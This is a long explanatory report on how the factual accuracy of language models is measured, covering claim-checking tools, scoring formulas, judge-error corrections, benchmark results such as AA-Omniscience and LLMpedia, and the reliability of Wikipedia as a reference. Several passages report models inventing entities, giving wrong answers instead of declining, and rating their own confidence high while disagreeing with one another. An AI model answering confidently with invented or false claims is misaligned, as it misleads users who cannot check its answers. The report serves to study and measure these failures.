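The search counts are averages over this test and a second one. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so a judge can't do well by passing everything. The older methods did poorly partly because they often split answers differently from the annotators, and the comparison scores a verdict only if its claim resembles one of the annotators' claims. The table also comes from EAVer's own developers. Even the best method passed more than a third of the unsupported claims. Even without any search, Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher macro-F1 than all the older methods that searched.

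The lower rows mostly show attempts to reduce the computation and searching that checking requires. *VeriFastScore* (2025) calculates that VeriScore needs 60 calls to models and search engines for a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, which takes about 100 seconds. VeriFastScore gathers search results for each sentence, then uses one model to extract and judge all the claims together. FIRE (2025) keeps searching for evidence on a claim until it can judge the claim.

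EAVer groups claims about the same person or thing. If the model is confident about a whole group, it judges the claims without searching. Otherwise, it searches once or twice, writes a short summary of what it found and uses it to judge every claim in the group. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model to do this with 1,447 worked examples, which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote after being given the correct verdicts. After training, the small model accepted 35.9% of unsupported claims, down from 89.7%. The method saves searches, but the model never looks up a false claim that it is confident is true.

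Researchers still use the older methods. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5, and *Stick to What You Know* combines VeriScore's splitting instructions with FActScore's judging instructions. Two papers that report "factual precision" may therefore have measured it with different splitters, sources and judges.

### Turning verdicts into a score

A model can raise its factual precision by saying less. A one-sentence biography whose only fact is a correct date scores 100%. FActScore also ignores questions that a model declines to answer, and ChatGPT declined for 14% of the people it was asked about. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of refusals and the number of facts per answer alongside the score.

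SAFE's measure, F1@K, includes a penalty for short answers. Let S be the number of supported claims in an answer and N the number of all its checked claims. K is the number of supported claims that would count as a complete answer. Then

precision P = S / N

recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it falls closer to the lower of them. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, the source supports 16 of them, and K is 32. Precision is 16/20 = 0.80, recall is 16/32 = 0.50, and F1 is 0.80/1.30, or about 0.62.

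Suppose another answer to the same question has 50 claims, and the source supports 32 of them. Its precision is 0.64 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.78. F1 ranks this answer higher, although more than a third of its claims lack support. That ranking may suit a reader who wants a full overview, but probably not one who will act on the answer without checking it.

The evaluator also has to choose K. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that the compared models produced on a type of question, which gave 32 for one set of general-knowledge questions and 11 for everyday chatbot requests. With K at 16, the 20-claim answer would score 0.89 instead of 0.62. Because K comes from the answers, adding a few models that make many claims can lower the scores of all the others. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of *supported* claims instead, which makes K smaller.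 Length visibly affected Song and colleagues' results. The version of GPT-3.5 that wrote about 16 sentences per answer averaged 56.0, while another version that wrote about nine averaged 43.5.

Neither measure accounts for how the claims fit together. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision. It covers her parents, her exclusion from the succession and the humiliation of being declared illegitimate. But it leaves out the most important part of the story, which is how she got back into the line of succession and became queen.

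A writer can also mislead on purpose by leaving things out. An account of the Haymarket trial could mention every weakness in the prosecution's case and omit the chemists' testimony, and a checker would find support for each sentence. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may not suit text with such implicit deception. A model can also mislead this way by accident, as in the invented answer about Bill Adair. Its two claims are true of different people with that name, so a checker that accepts evidence about the wrong one gives the answer full marks even though no single person fits both claims.

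### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If we know how often a judge is wrong, we can estimate what the score would have been without its mistakes. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 90% of the claims that the source supports and 90% of those it doesn't. A model produces 800 claims, and the source supports 700 of them. The judge passes 630 of these and wrongly passes 10 of the other 100. The observed precision is 640/800, or 80%, although the true precision is 87.5%.

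To work backwards from any observed score, let *s* be that score, *a* the share of supported claims that the judge passes, and *b* the share of unsupported claims that it passes. If the true rate is *t*, then *s* = *at* + *b*(1 − *t*), which gives

*t* = (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

In the example, this is (0.80 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.875.

A judge's errors also make models look more alike than they are. Suppose a judge passes 95% of supported claims and half of unsupported ones, roughly the share that FActScore and VeriScore passed in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. A model with 60% of its claims supported will score 77%, and one with 80% supported will score 86%. Both scores are too high, and the 20-point difference between the models shrinks to 9 points.

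The correction works only if *a* and *b* are right for the answers being checked. To measure them, people have to judge a sample of the same kind of claims, and the rates can differ from one model's answers to another's. Min and colleagues report that their automatic score came within two percentage points of the human one, but only when they used different judges for different models. The judge that was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT was off by 9.9 for Perplexity AI, and they needed human verdicts to know which judge to use. But both judges they recommend ranked the three systems correctly, so automatic scores may be more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often any one model is right.

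A judge can also be often wrong about individual claims and still give an accurate total, if it wrongly accepts about as many claims as it wrongly rejects. Such a judge is good enough for ranking models but not for checking whether a particular sentence is true.

### Five models, one claim

Someone with a single claim to check may skip the steps above and ask a chatbot for a verdict. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov (2026) tested how much the verdict depends on which chatbot is asked. He took 1,000 claims that users had submitted to Lenz, the fact-checking platform he runs, and asked five leading systems to label each one True, Mostly True, Misleading or False, without explanation. The systems did not all give the same label on 67% of the claims. On 21%, at least one answered True and another False. Jordanov argued that only one label can be correct for each claim, so whenever the labels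 differed, at least one system was wrong.

He posted the study to Hacker News as kostaj, in the thread *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, where readers objected that he hadn't defined the labels. Many misleading statements are true, so two systems could agree about the facts and still choose different labels. The systems also had no way to answer "I don't know". One claim was that Ukraine had carried out a drone attack on Moscow on 18 May 2026. Three of the five systems couldn't search the web, so they had to guess.

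Jordanov answered that he had tried an "abstain" option but dropped it because some models seemed to use it to avoid hard questions. He also pointed to the 21% of claims that received both True and False labels. That is a fair reply to the complaint about vague labels, but not to the one about forced guesses, because two systems that are guessing will often give opposite answers. The two systems with web search chose different labels for 42% of the claims, which is better evidence, though vague labels probably account for some of this too.

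In August, Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) published a revised version in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They defined five labels from True to False, gave all five systems web search and asked for a short explanation before each verdict. The systems still disagreed on 63% of 997 claims, but the share of claims that received both a True and a False verdict fell from 21% to 3%. The claims and most of the systems were new, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from the better instructions. Many of the disagreements were small, such as True against Mostly True, but on 23% of the claims the verdicts were at least two labels apart.

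The systems rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers, so a user who asked only one of them would usually get no warning that the others disagreed.

Neither version can show which systems were right, because nobody had established the correct labels. Lenz also has a commercial interest in the finding that general chatbots are unreliable fact-checkers. Each system did its own searching, so some of the disagreement comes from different evidence rather than different judgement. Trained human annotators also disagree on such labels. On AVeriTeC, a large collection of real fact-checks cited in the May version, their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

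### Looking up a claim in a database

Using a structured database can avoid most of this interpretation. The program turns a claim such as "Springfield is the capital of Illinois" into an item, a property and a value, finds the matching entry and compares the values.

Most claims need more work than this. To check the earlier claim that "Bill Adair played professional baseball" in a database such as Wikidata, the program has to choose between separate entries for the journalist and the baseball player. If it uses the rest of the answer to choose, it will look under the journalist and find no baseball career. Separate entries make the namesake problem easier to notice than in a text search, but the program can still pick the wrong one.

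Next, the program has to find the right property. People may say that somebody "runs", "leads" or "took over" a country, and all three may correspond to the property "head of government". The program also has to check dates. A database may list both Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham as heads of the British government, each with the dates of his term. A program that ignores the dates will find Starmer's name and pass the claim that he is prime minister in September 2026.

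A model's value can differ from the source's without conflicting with it. "1886" agrees with "4 May 1886" because it is only less precise, but "4 May 1887" conflicts with both. If the database lists six of a film's actors and the model names a seventh, there is no conflict, because the list may be incomplete.

The program should also treat a missing entry as "not covered". Some software treats anything absent from a database as false, which computer scientists call the closed-world assumption. This is safe only when the list is known to be complete. For example, a program can use a database of all 50 American states to refute the claim that there is a state called Jefferson. Even when an entry conflicts with the claim, the entry may be wrong.

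This matching is necessary because the model writes its answer before anyone looks for the evidence. A tool called SymGen instead has the model identify its source as it writes. MIT's *Making it easier to verify an AI model’s responses* (2024) gives the example of a table of statistics from a basketball game. Where the model would normally write "Portland Trailblazers", it writes the name of the table cell that contains those words. A simple program then copies in the cell's contents, so the model can't misquote them. Readers can hover over any highlighted phrase to see where it came from, and focus their checking on the text that isn't highlighted.

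In a user study, people checked answers about 20% faster with SymGen than with standard methods. The tool works only with data in tables, and it can't detect when the model chose the wrong cell. If the model describes the first-half score as the final score, SymGen will copy the number accurately and highlight it, and a hurried reader may take the highlight as proof that the sentence is correct.

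## How well do current models score when their claims are checked?

A claim in a model's answer can fail a check because it is false, because the source it is checked against does not cover it, or because it is true but cites a page that does not support it. Most tests measure only one or two of these failures, so the same model can look nearly perfect on one test and unreliable on another.

### Writing down what a model knows

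Most tests use questions that researchers chose, but *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examined a model's statements about subjects nobody had picked in advance. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for all the facts it could give about the engineer Vannevar Bush, each written as an item, a property and a value. The model then identified the named entities among the values, such as MIT, and the researchers asked about each of those in turn. The process took 27 hours, cost $3,500 in fees, and produced GPTKB, a database of 101 million statements about 2.9 million entities.

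To check a sample, they searched the web for each statement and had a second model judge it from the top five extracts. It rated 31% of the statements true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false. The web searches confirmed only 74% of the entities, and some of the others probably don't exist. GPT-4o-mini had apparently invented some fictional characters by increasing the number in a name, producing both "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI".

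*GPTKB v1.5* (2025) repeated the exercise with the larger GPT-4.1. A manual check of 100 statements found 75% correct and 14% incorrect, while an automated check of 1,000 found 75.5% correct and 19.5% incorrect. Most of the remaining statements made too little sense to judge. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) is smaller, with 38.4 million statements, but is designed to distinguish between namesakes such as the two Bill Adairs.

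### A million articles from memory

People mostly read chatbot answers as prose, so Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had models write encyclopedia articles instead of database entries. They again started with Vannevar Bush. The model wrote an article containing links, software removed duplicates and generic links such as "engineer", and the model then wrote an article on each remaining subject, all without access to search. GPT-5-mini produced about a million articles this way, and the open models DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 produced about 120,000 each. Smaller runs on particular topics brought the total to about 1.3 million.

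A follow-up paper, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), makes clear that the audit covered a sample of 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects, although the original paper's abstract says it covered every claim. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article and gave each claim one of the three usual verdicts. The evidence was the subject's Wikipedia page or, in a second check, up to three pages from other websites, mostly sites rated for quality in advance. The software searched only for the subject's name, so the article's wording could not influence which pages it found. But it never searched for evidence on particular claims, which probably left more claims that the pages did not address.

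These are the results for GPT-5-mini:

| Subjects | With usable evidence | Supported | Contradicted | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link from Bush | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Three links from Bush | 168 of 200 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| Six links from Bush | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample, checked against Wikipedia | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Those missing from Wikipedia, checked against other websites | 311 of 433 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

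The headline figure of 68.4% applies only to the 567 subjects that have a Wikipedia page. Saeed and Razniewski revised it from 74.7% in the first version of the paper. The last two rows leave out 122 subjects for which the software found no usable page anywhere. If we combine the two rows and count every claim about those 122 subjects as not covered, the sources support about 57% of GPT-5-mini's claims in the random sample, contradict 1% and do not cover 42%.

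### How many of the uncovered claims are false?

Saeed and Razniewski conclude in the original paper that the model has "a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem". In their follow-up, they say more cautiously that the evidence cannot distinguish obscure knowledge from plausible invention. The cautious conclusion is right, because on subjects with a Wikipedia page, the share of true claims could be anywhere from 68% to 99%, depending on how many of the uncovered claims are true. If half of them are true, the share is about 84%.

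At least some of the claims that Wikipedia does not cover are true. In GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and did not cover the other six. Other websites supported five of those six. This is only one article, though, and it is about a well-documented conference.

There are also reasons to expect more errors among the uncovered claims than among the covered ones. Kalai and colleagues' result, described earlier, predicts that models make most of their errors on facts that appear rarely in the training text, and Wikipedia is likely to leave out many of the same facts. In the manual check of GPTKB v1.5, only 11% of statements went without a verdict, and 14% were incorrect. That figure doesn't carry over directly, because a different model wrote the statements in a different format. But GPT-5-mini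 also had a higher error rate in a trial run of LLMpedia with the same settings, where only 6% of claims were uncovered and 4.5% were false. The 1.2% error rate is therefore best read as a minimum.

The judge also makes mistakes. A person checked 99 of its Wikipedia verdicts, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 88% of the "supported", 82% of the "refuted" and 94% of the "insufficient" verdicts. Saeed and Razniewski argue that the mistakes largely cancel out, because the person's totals for the three verdicts were close to the judge's. But they cancel out only when the sample has equal numbers of each verdict, and the full audit had more than twice as many "supported" verdicts as "insufficient" ones. If 12% of the "supported" verdicts are wrong, the 68.4% support rate falls by about eight points, and the supported claims that the judge missed can add back only about two. The agreement rates are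 also rough. An 82% rate means the person agreed with 27 "refuted" verdicts, yet the published totals show only 24 claims that the person judged refuted.

### Why a multiple-choice test gives a higher score

Leading models score above 90% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test on academic and professional subjects. Saeed and Razniewski say that GPT-5-mini's 68.4% is more than 21 points below this. Missing evidence is counted differently in the two scores, so the gap between them doesn't directly measure a difference in reliability.

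Every MMLU question has a reference answer, so no answer can be "not covered". In the audit, nearly all the claims not counted as supported were uncovered. If we leave those out, as Saeed and Razniewski do in a measure they call precision, GPT-5-mini scores 97.1%, higher than the MMLU figure. So whether the model does better or worse in the audit than on MMLU depends on how the evaluator treats uncovered claims.

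Scores also depend on which subjects are checked. People who write test questions need to know the answers, so they mostly ask about well-documented subjects. The ten subjects one link from Bush are also well documented, and 94% of GPT-5-mini's claims about them were supported, about as high as the MMLU scores. The supported share falls as the links lead to more obscure subjects, even though the audit only counts subjects with Wikipedia pages. The pages on obscure subjects are probably shorter and leave out more of what the model wrote.

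Guessing explains much less. With four options per question, a model that knows 87% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 90%, so guessing adds only about three points. A model writing an article also has an advantage over one taking a test, because it can leave out what it doesn't know. That should raise its audit score, unless it makes things up to fill the gaps.

### Three models, three encyclopedias

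The three models started from the same article but soon wrote about different subjects. Only 7.3% of all their subjects appear in all three 120,000-article collections. These shared subjects make up about 17% of each model's articles. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) found, according to the LLMpedia paper, that such crawls differ much more between models than between repeated runs of one model, so chance probably explains little of the low overlap. But the low overlap doesn't show that the models know different things, because each run stopped at about 120,000 articles and nobody asked one model about the subjects another had chosen.

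On the shared subjects, Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims, 85.8% of DeepSeek's and 79.1% of Llama's. On samples of each model's own subjects, the figures fell to 78.6%, 77.6% and 64.5%. Most of the drop came from claims that Wikipedia didn't cover.

Saeed and Razniewski also compared LLMpedia with Grokipedia on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects. Wikipedia supported 86.0% of the claims GPT-5-mini wrote from memory and contradicted 0.8%. For Grokipedia, the figures were 79.1% and 1.8%, although its text is much closer to Wikipedia's. Other websites also contradicted more of Grokipedia's claims, 1.7% against 0.7%. LLMpedia is the researchers' own system. Grokipedia's articles are also more than three times as long, so they may include more details that are hard to confirm. Still, access to sources evidently did not make Grok more accurate than a small model without them.

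A claim audit can miss a political slant. In another experiment, the models wrote about Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia, sometimes with instructions to take a left-leaning or conservative view. The left-leaning articles used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per thousand words than the conservative ones. Yet across all the topics tested, changing the viewpoint changed a model's precision by at most 3.6 points.

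### Short questions and "I don't know"

A model can decline to answer a short question, but it has little opportunity to admit ignorance when writing an encyclopedia article. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which draws its questions from a structured database, counts refusals separately from errors. GPT-5-mini declined 49.67% of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.8%, but Gemma answered 58.67% wrongly and Llama only 30%, because Llama declined far more often.

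The company Artificial Analysis runs a larger test called AA-Omniscience, which originally had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2025) gives one point for a correct answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for a refusal. The final score runs from −100 to 100. A language-model agent generated the questions, so its mistakes may have ended up in the reference answers.

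In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%. Its score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered the other 10%.

Carbon got its higher score by declining more. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Carbon's was 11%. Let *A* be its percentage of correct answers and *W* its percentage of wrong ones. Then

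*A* − *W* = 54

*W* = 0.11 × (100 − *A*),

which gives *A* ≈ 59 and *W* ≈ 5. The two models compare as follows, with rounded figures:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |

A user who can easily check the answers may prefer Fable, which answers more questions correctly, but Carbon is probably the better choice for someone who cannot, because it gives less than a quarter as many wrong answers. Fable's hallucination rate of 69% means that when it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time. People often misread this rate as meaning that most of its answers are wrong.

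The hallucination rate is also misleading by itself, because a model can lower it by declining to answer nearly every question. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. On the October version, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, so it cannot have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

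GPT-6 Astra led the earlier version of the test with a score of 44. On that version, only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test appeared in November 2025, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Astra's 44 is not comparable with Opus 5.5's 48, because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, and most models now score lower.

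OpenAI's later progress came mostly from fewer wrong answers. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly and scored 20, so it got about 37% wrong. Astra scored 24 points higher. It was not among the three most accurate entries, the lowest of which answered 65% correctly, so it got at most about 21% wrong. The drop in wrong answers therefore accounts for at least two-thirds of Astra's gain.

Anthropic tests its models in a similar way on 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult questions written by people. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's own results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly without web search and was unsure about 12.9%. It answered the other 27% incorrectly, for a net score of 33. Opus 4.6 got 41% right.

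### Answers written with search

Web search should help most with the obscure facts that models reproduce poorly from their training data. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, with and without web browsing. Up to 5.8% of its responses contained incorrect information with browsing, and up to 10.9% without it, as CCStartup (2026) reports from the company's documentation. A language model graded the responses by checking them against the web. A response that only says "I don't know" would presumably count as error-free, because it contains no false claim.

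The error rate in the same tests is much lower if we count claims instead of responses. AIgazine reports that only 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, although 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Both can be true because a response makes several claims, and one error is enough to count against the whole response. If errors were independent, a response with seven claims, each with a 0.8% chance of being wrong, would contain an error 5.5% of the time. Both reported rates may be too low, since automatic judges tend to pass unsupported claims.

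None of these tests shows whether a citation supports its claim. LLMpedia's articles were written without sources, and the short-question tests score only the answer. OpenAI's grader searched for its own evidence, so it could pass a true claim even if the model had cited an irrelevant page. Suppose a chatbot says that the court in the Haymarket trial heard 118 witnesses and links to a page that never mentions the number. Messer-Kruse's essay supports the claim, so a claim audit would pass it, but a reader who followed the link could not confirm it.

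To find such failures, a checker has to open the cited page and judge whether that page alone supports the claim. This is easier than an ordinary claim audit because the checker doesn't have to search for evidence. But a citation check can't replace the audit, especially for news, where a page may have been correct when it was written but is now out of date. DeepSeek's outdated answer about the prime minister, for example, would have passed a citation check if it had linked to an article from June.

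## When a model and a human source disagree, which is wrong?

So far, a model has lost points whenever its answer conflicted with the source. This scoring treats the source as correct, but encyclopedias, newspapers and answer keys all contain mistakes. When a model and a source disagree, the chance that the source is wrong depends on how often each is wrong.

### The odds in a disagreement

Take a claim that is either true or false. Let *m* be the chance that the model is wrong about it and *s* the chance that the source is wrong. Suppose their errors are independent, so that a mistake in the source makes a mistake by the model neither more nor less likely. With only two possible answers, the model and the source disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. The two cases have these probabilities:

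source wrong, model right: *s*(1 − *m*)

model wrong, source right: *m*(1 − *s*)

The chance that the source is at fault in a disagreement is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

*s*(1 − *m*) / [*s*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *s*)]

Here is what this means for 10,000 claims if the source is wrong about 3% of them, or 300:

| Model's error rate | Disagreements | Source wrong | Model wrong | Chance that the source is at fault |
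|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,120 | 210 | 2,910 | 7% |
| 10% | 1,240 | 270 | 970 | 22% |
| 5% | 770 | 285 | 485 | 37% |
| 3% | 582 | 291 | 291 | 50% |
| 1% | 394 | 297 | 97 | 75% |

A better model is more useful for finding the source's errors mainly because it makes fewer errors of its own. These fall from 2,910 with the worst model in the table to 97 with the best. The number of source errors exposed changes much less, since even the worst model disagrees with the source on 210 of the source's 300 errors. Someone using the worst model to look for mistakes in the source would have to investigate about 15 disagreements to find one. With the best model, three out of four disagreements would reveal a mistake in the source.

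The weakest assumption here is that the model's errors are independent of the source's, because developers train models on the same sources. Suppose a model repeats half of the source's 300 errors and is wrong about 5% of the 9,700 claims that the source gets right. The source is then wrong in 150 disagreements and the model in 485, so the chance that the source is wrong in a given disagreement falls from 37% to 24%. Comparing the two won't reveal the other 150 errors in the source, because the model repeats them.

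The assumption that there are only two possible answers matters less. A model and an encyclopedia can give different birth years for somebody and both be wrong, but with error rates of 5% and 3% this would happen for at most 15 of the 10,000 claims. More often, the two don't disagree and the checker has misread one of them.

A third source will often settle a real disagreement. Suppose there is a 37% chance that the human source is wrong, and we consult a third source that is also wrong 3% of the time, with errors independent of the other two. If the third source agrees with the model, the chance that the human source is wrong rises to 95%. If it agrees with the human source, that chance falls to about 2%.

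### How accurate is Wikipedia?

To use the formula, a checker needs an error rate for the source, and nobody has a good one for Wikipedia. The best-known evidence is a comparison that *Nature* published in December 2005. Its reporters sent experts 50 pairs of science articles, one from Wikipedia and one from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* website, without telling them which was which. The 42 usable reviews listed 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, or about four and three per article. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors, such as misinterpretations of important concepts. The worst pair was on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev. A historian of science found 19 errors in the Wikipedia article and eight in the *Britannica* one, including a statement that Mendeleev was the 14th child in his family, when he was the 13th.

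*Britannica* accused the journal of sloppiness and demanded a retraction. Nature (2006) replied that *Britannica* had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points. It admitted that its staff had not checked whether the reviewers' criticisms were right, but argued that any mistaken ones would have affected both encyclopedias equally, since the reviewers didn't know which article was which. That argument is a good defence of the comparison but not of the totals, because mistaken criticisms would make both encyclopedias look worse than they were. The totals also don't give an error rate, because they include omissions and nobody counted the correct statements in the articles.

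That comparison is out of date. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), an overview of research on Wikipedia, reports that larger repeats suggest Wikipedia now typically surpasses general encyclopedias such as *Britannica*.

Accuracy also varies a lot by subject. A 2014 study in *PLOS ONE* compared Wikipedia's drug information with a pharmacology textbook and found it 99.7% accurate. A 2008 paper in *Reference Services Review* put the accuracy of nine Wikipedia articles on history at 80%, against at least 95% for other reference works. Both figures are old and the history sample is tiny, but they show how much the subject could matter. Suppose a model with an error rate of 5% disagrees with Wikipedia. The chance that Wikipedia is wrong is about 5% if its error rate is 0.3%, but 83% if its error rate is 20%. A checker should therefore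 use error rates for both the model and the source that are specific to the kind of claim in question.

Specialists who compare Wikipedia with textbooks often complain about what it leaves out. The pharmacology study found Wikipedia's drug information only 84% complete. Yacob, Lotfi and colleagues (2020), in *Wikipedia in Vascular Surgery Medical Education*, had two medical trainees compare articles on eight topics with the matching parts of a surgery textbook. On a 23-point scale for completeness, Wikipedia averaged 12.5 and the textbook 21.3. The study has weaknesses, since the trainees knew which text was which and the researchers first looked up the articles in 2013. The trainees also gave one article a single point for completeness but the highest quality rating of the eight Wikipedia articles, probably because a search for "critical limb ischemia" had led to a more general article on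 peripheral vascular disease.

*Situating Wikipedia as a health information resource in various contexts* reviews studies of Wikipedia as a source of health information and finds that their methods and their conclusions about its reliability vary. Some compare Wikipedia with reference tools written for doctors, which is too high a standard for a general encyclopedia. Missing information is also less serious for a checker than an error, because it should lead only to the verdict "not covered".

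### Other language editions

Most of this evidence concerns English Wikipedia, which has far more volunteers than any other edition. Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*, list 122,379 active users for the English edition and 17,728 for the French, the next largest in their table. The English edition has 6,508 featured articles, which editors have chosen as the best, while the Japanese edition has 92.

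Software has written much of some smaller Wikipedia editions. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) reports that over half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions are automatically generated, and that a single user generated more than a million articles, of disputed quality, in the Egyptian Arabic edition. These programs are often much simpler than language models. Wikipedia's first bot wrote articles from United States census results, and such an article is probably as accurate as the census. But it doesn't pool the knowledge of many editors, and a checker who treats it as a human source separate from the census will count the census twice.

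Editions also differ in how they cite sources, which can mislead a checker who takes footnotes as a sign of quality. In featured articles, the typical share of sentences with a citation is between 40% and 57% in most of the ten editions that Baigutanova and colleagues studied, but only 23% in German. German editors often list their sources at the end of an article without linking them to particular sentences.

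Two Wikipedia editions can also contradict each other. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a guide to studying neutrality, suggests comparing editions on culture-specific topics, for example Japanese Wikipedia with German. Such a comparison might show that the two groups of editors rely on different national literatures. The formula is of little help then, because it requires a claim with one right answer.

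### Does Wikipedia lean to the left?

Elon Musk and other critics accuse Wikipedia of left-wing bias, and some evidence supports them. An audit by Vlahos and colleagues found that Wikipedia favours socially liberal politicians. They also cite earlier research in which both Wikipedia and Grokipedia mostly framed their subjects in left-leaning ways, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia. Critics might argue that if an encyclopedia set up to correct the bias still leans left, Wikipedia must lean quite far. However, the two earlier studies of ideology were small, with one comparing six pairs of articles and the other 395.

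Wikipedia's defenders reply that many such comparisons measure something other than slant. According to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, researchers traced differences between Wikipedia and *Britannica* on American politics to Wikipedia's much longer articles and broader coverage of topics. A longer article can contain more loaded phrases without using them at a higher rate. Defenders can also point to research, cited in *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History*, which found that articles on contentious topics tend to become better when their editors are more politically polarized. That is some reason to trust the editing process, although a high-quality article can still be slanted.

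The two sides also disagree about what neutrality requires. Wikipedia's rules require editors to give each view space in proportion to its support in reliable published sources, as Messer-Kruse learned. If those sources lean left, a faithful summary of them will too. An editor would call that article neutral, but a critic would call it biased and probably object to the choice of sources. Counting more loaded words won't resolve this disagreement. The guide on neutrality research suggests comparing articles with the sources they cite, which would at least show whether the slant comes from the editors or their sources.

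Slant may affect the wording of an article more than its factual claims. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compared the two encyclopedias on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. It found that they describe largely the same relationships between the people and groups involved, but Grokipedia uses more moralizing and conflict-related language. A checker who compares names, dates and events may get the same verdicts from both. But if a model calls a policy "harsh" and the encyclopedia calls it "firm", neither is wrong in the formula's sense, and a checker should not score the difference as an error.

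### Looking for contradictions inside Wikipedia

A checker can look for errors in Wikipedia by comparing it with a model's memory, but when the two disagree, the model may be wrong. Comparing Wikipedia articles with each other doesn't depend on the model's memory. If two articles give different dates for the same event, at least one of them is wrong.

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a system called CLAIRE to find contradictions within Wikipedia. A language model splits an article into atomic facts, and CLAIRE searches all of English Wikipedia for anything that conflicts with each one. Ordinary fact-checking software can stop when it finds one passage that settles a claim, but CLAIRE has to keep searching because a contradiction may be on another page.

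The search takes up to ten steps. At each step, the model chooses what to do next based on what it has found. It can retrieve another 15 passages, get an explanation of a technical term such as the tie-break rules in tennis, or get help telling apart people or things with the same name. At the end, it scores from 0 to 1 how likely it is that something in Wikipedia contradicts the fact. A person then reads the evidence and decides.

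One of the contradictions in the resulting dataset concerns the Brazilian architect Lúcio Costa. The article on his colleague Oscar Niemeyer gave Costa's age in 1936 as 29. Costa's own article gave his date of birth as 27 February 1902, which would make him 34. An editor would have to read both articles and do the subtraction to notice the problem.

To estimate how common such contradictions are, Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from a copy of English Wikipedia saved on 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). If the rate holds for the whole encyclopedia, between 38 million and 122 million facts conflict with something else in it. The true share is probably higher than 3.3%, since nobody checked the facts CLAIRE did not flag.

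The paper also gives rates by subject, from 5.6% in mathematics to 17.7% in history. These can't be rates of confirmed contradictions in the same sample, because even the lowest is well above the overall rate of 3.3%. The ranking seems plausible, but the percentages shouldn't go into any calculation.

Numbers cause more than half of the contradictions. Semnani and colleagues sorted the 331 that people had confirmed in a larger dataset:

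| Type of contradiction | Share |
|---|---|
| Numbers that differ by one unit | 23.0% |
| Numbers that differ by more | 31.7% |
| Statements that logically conflict | 17.5% |
| Different definitions of a term | 10.6% |
| Dates, durations or order of events | 7.9% |
| Wrong person, organization or place | 6.0% |
| Categories or locations | 3.3% |

### How well does CLAIRE work without people?

Of the 44 facts that CLAIRE flagged in the random sample, 21 were false alarms. To test CLAIRE more thoroughly, Semnani and colleagues built the dataset used for the table from 955 facts in Wikipedia's most important articles. They used a simple filter to select facts that might be contradicted, so these facts are harder to judge than random ones.

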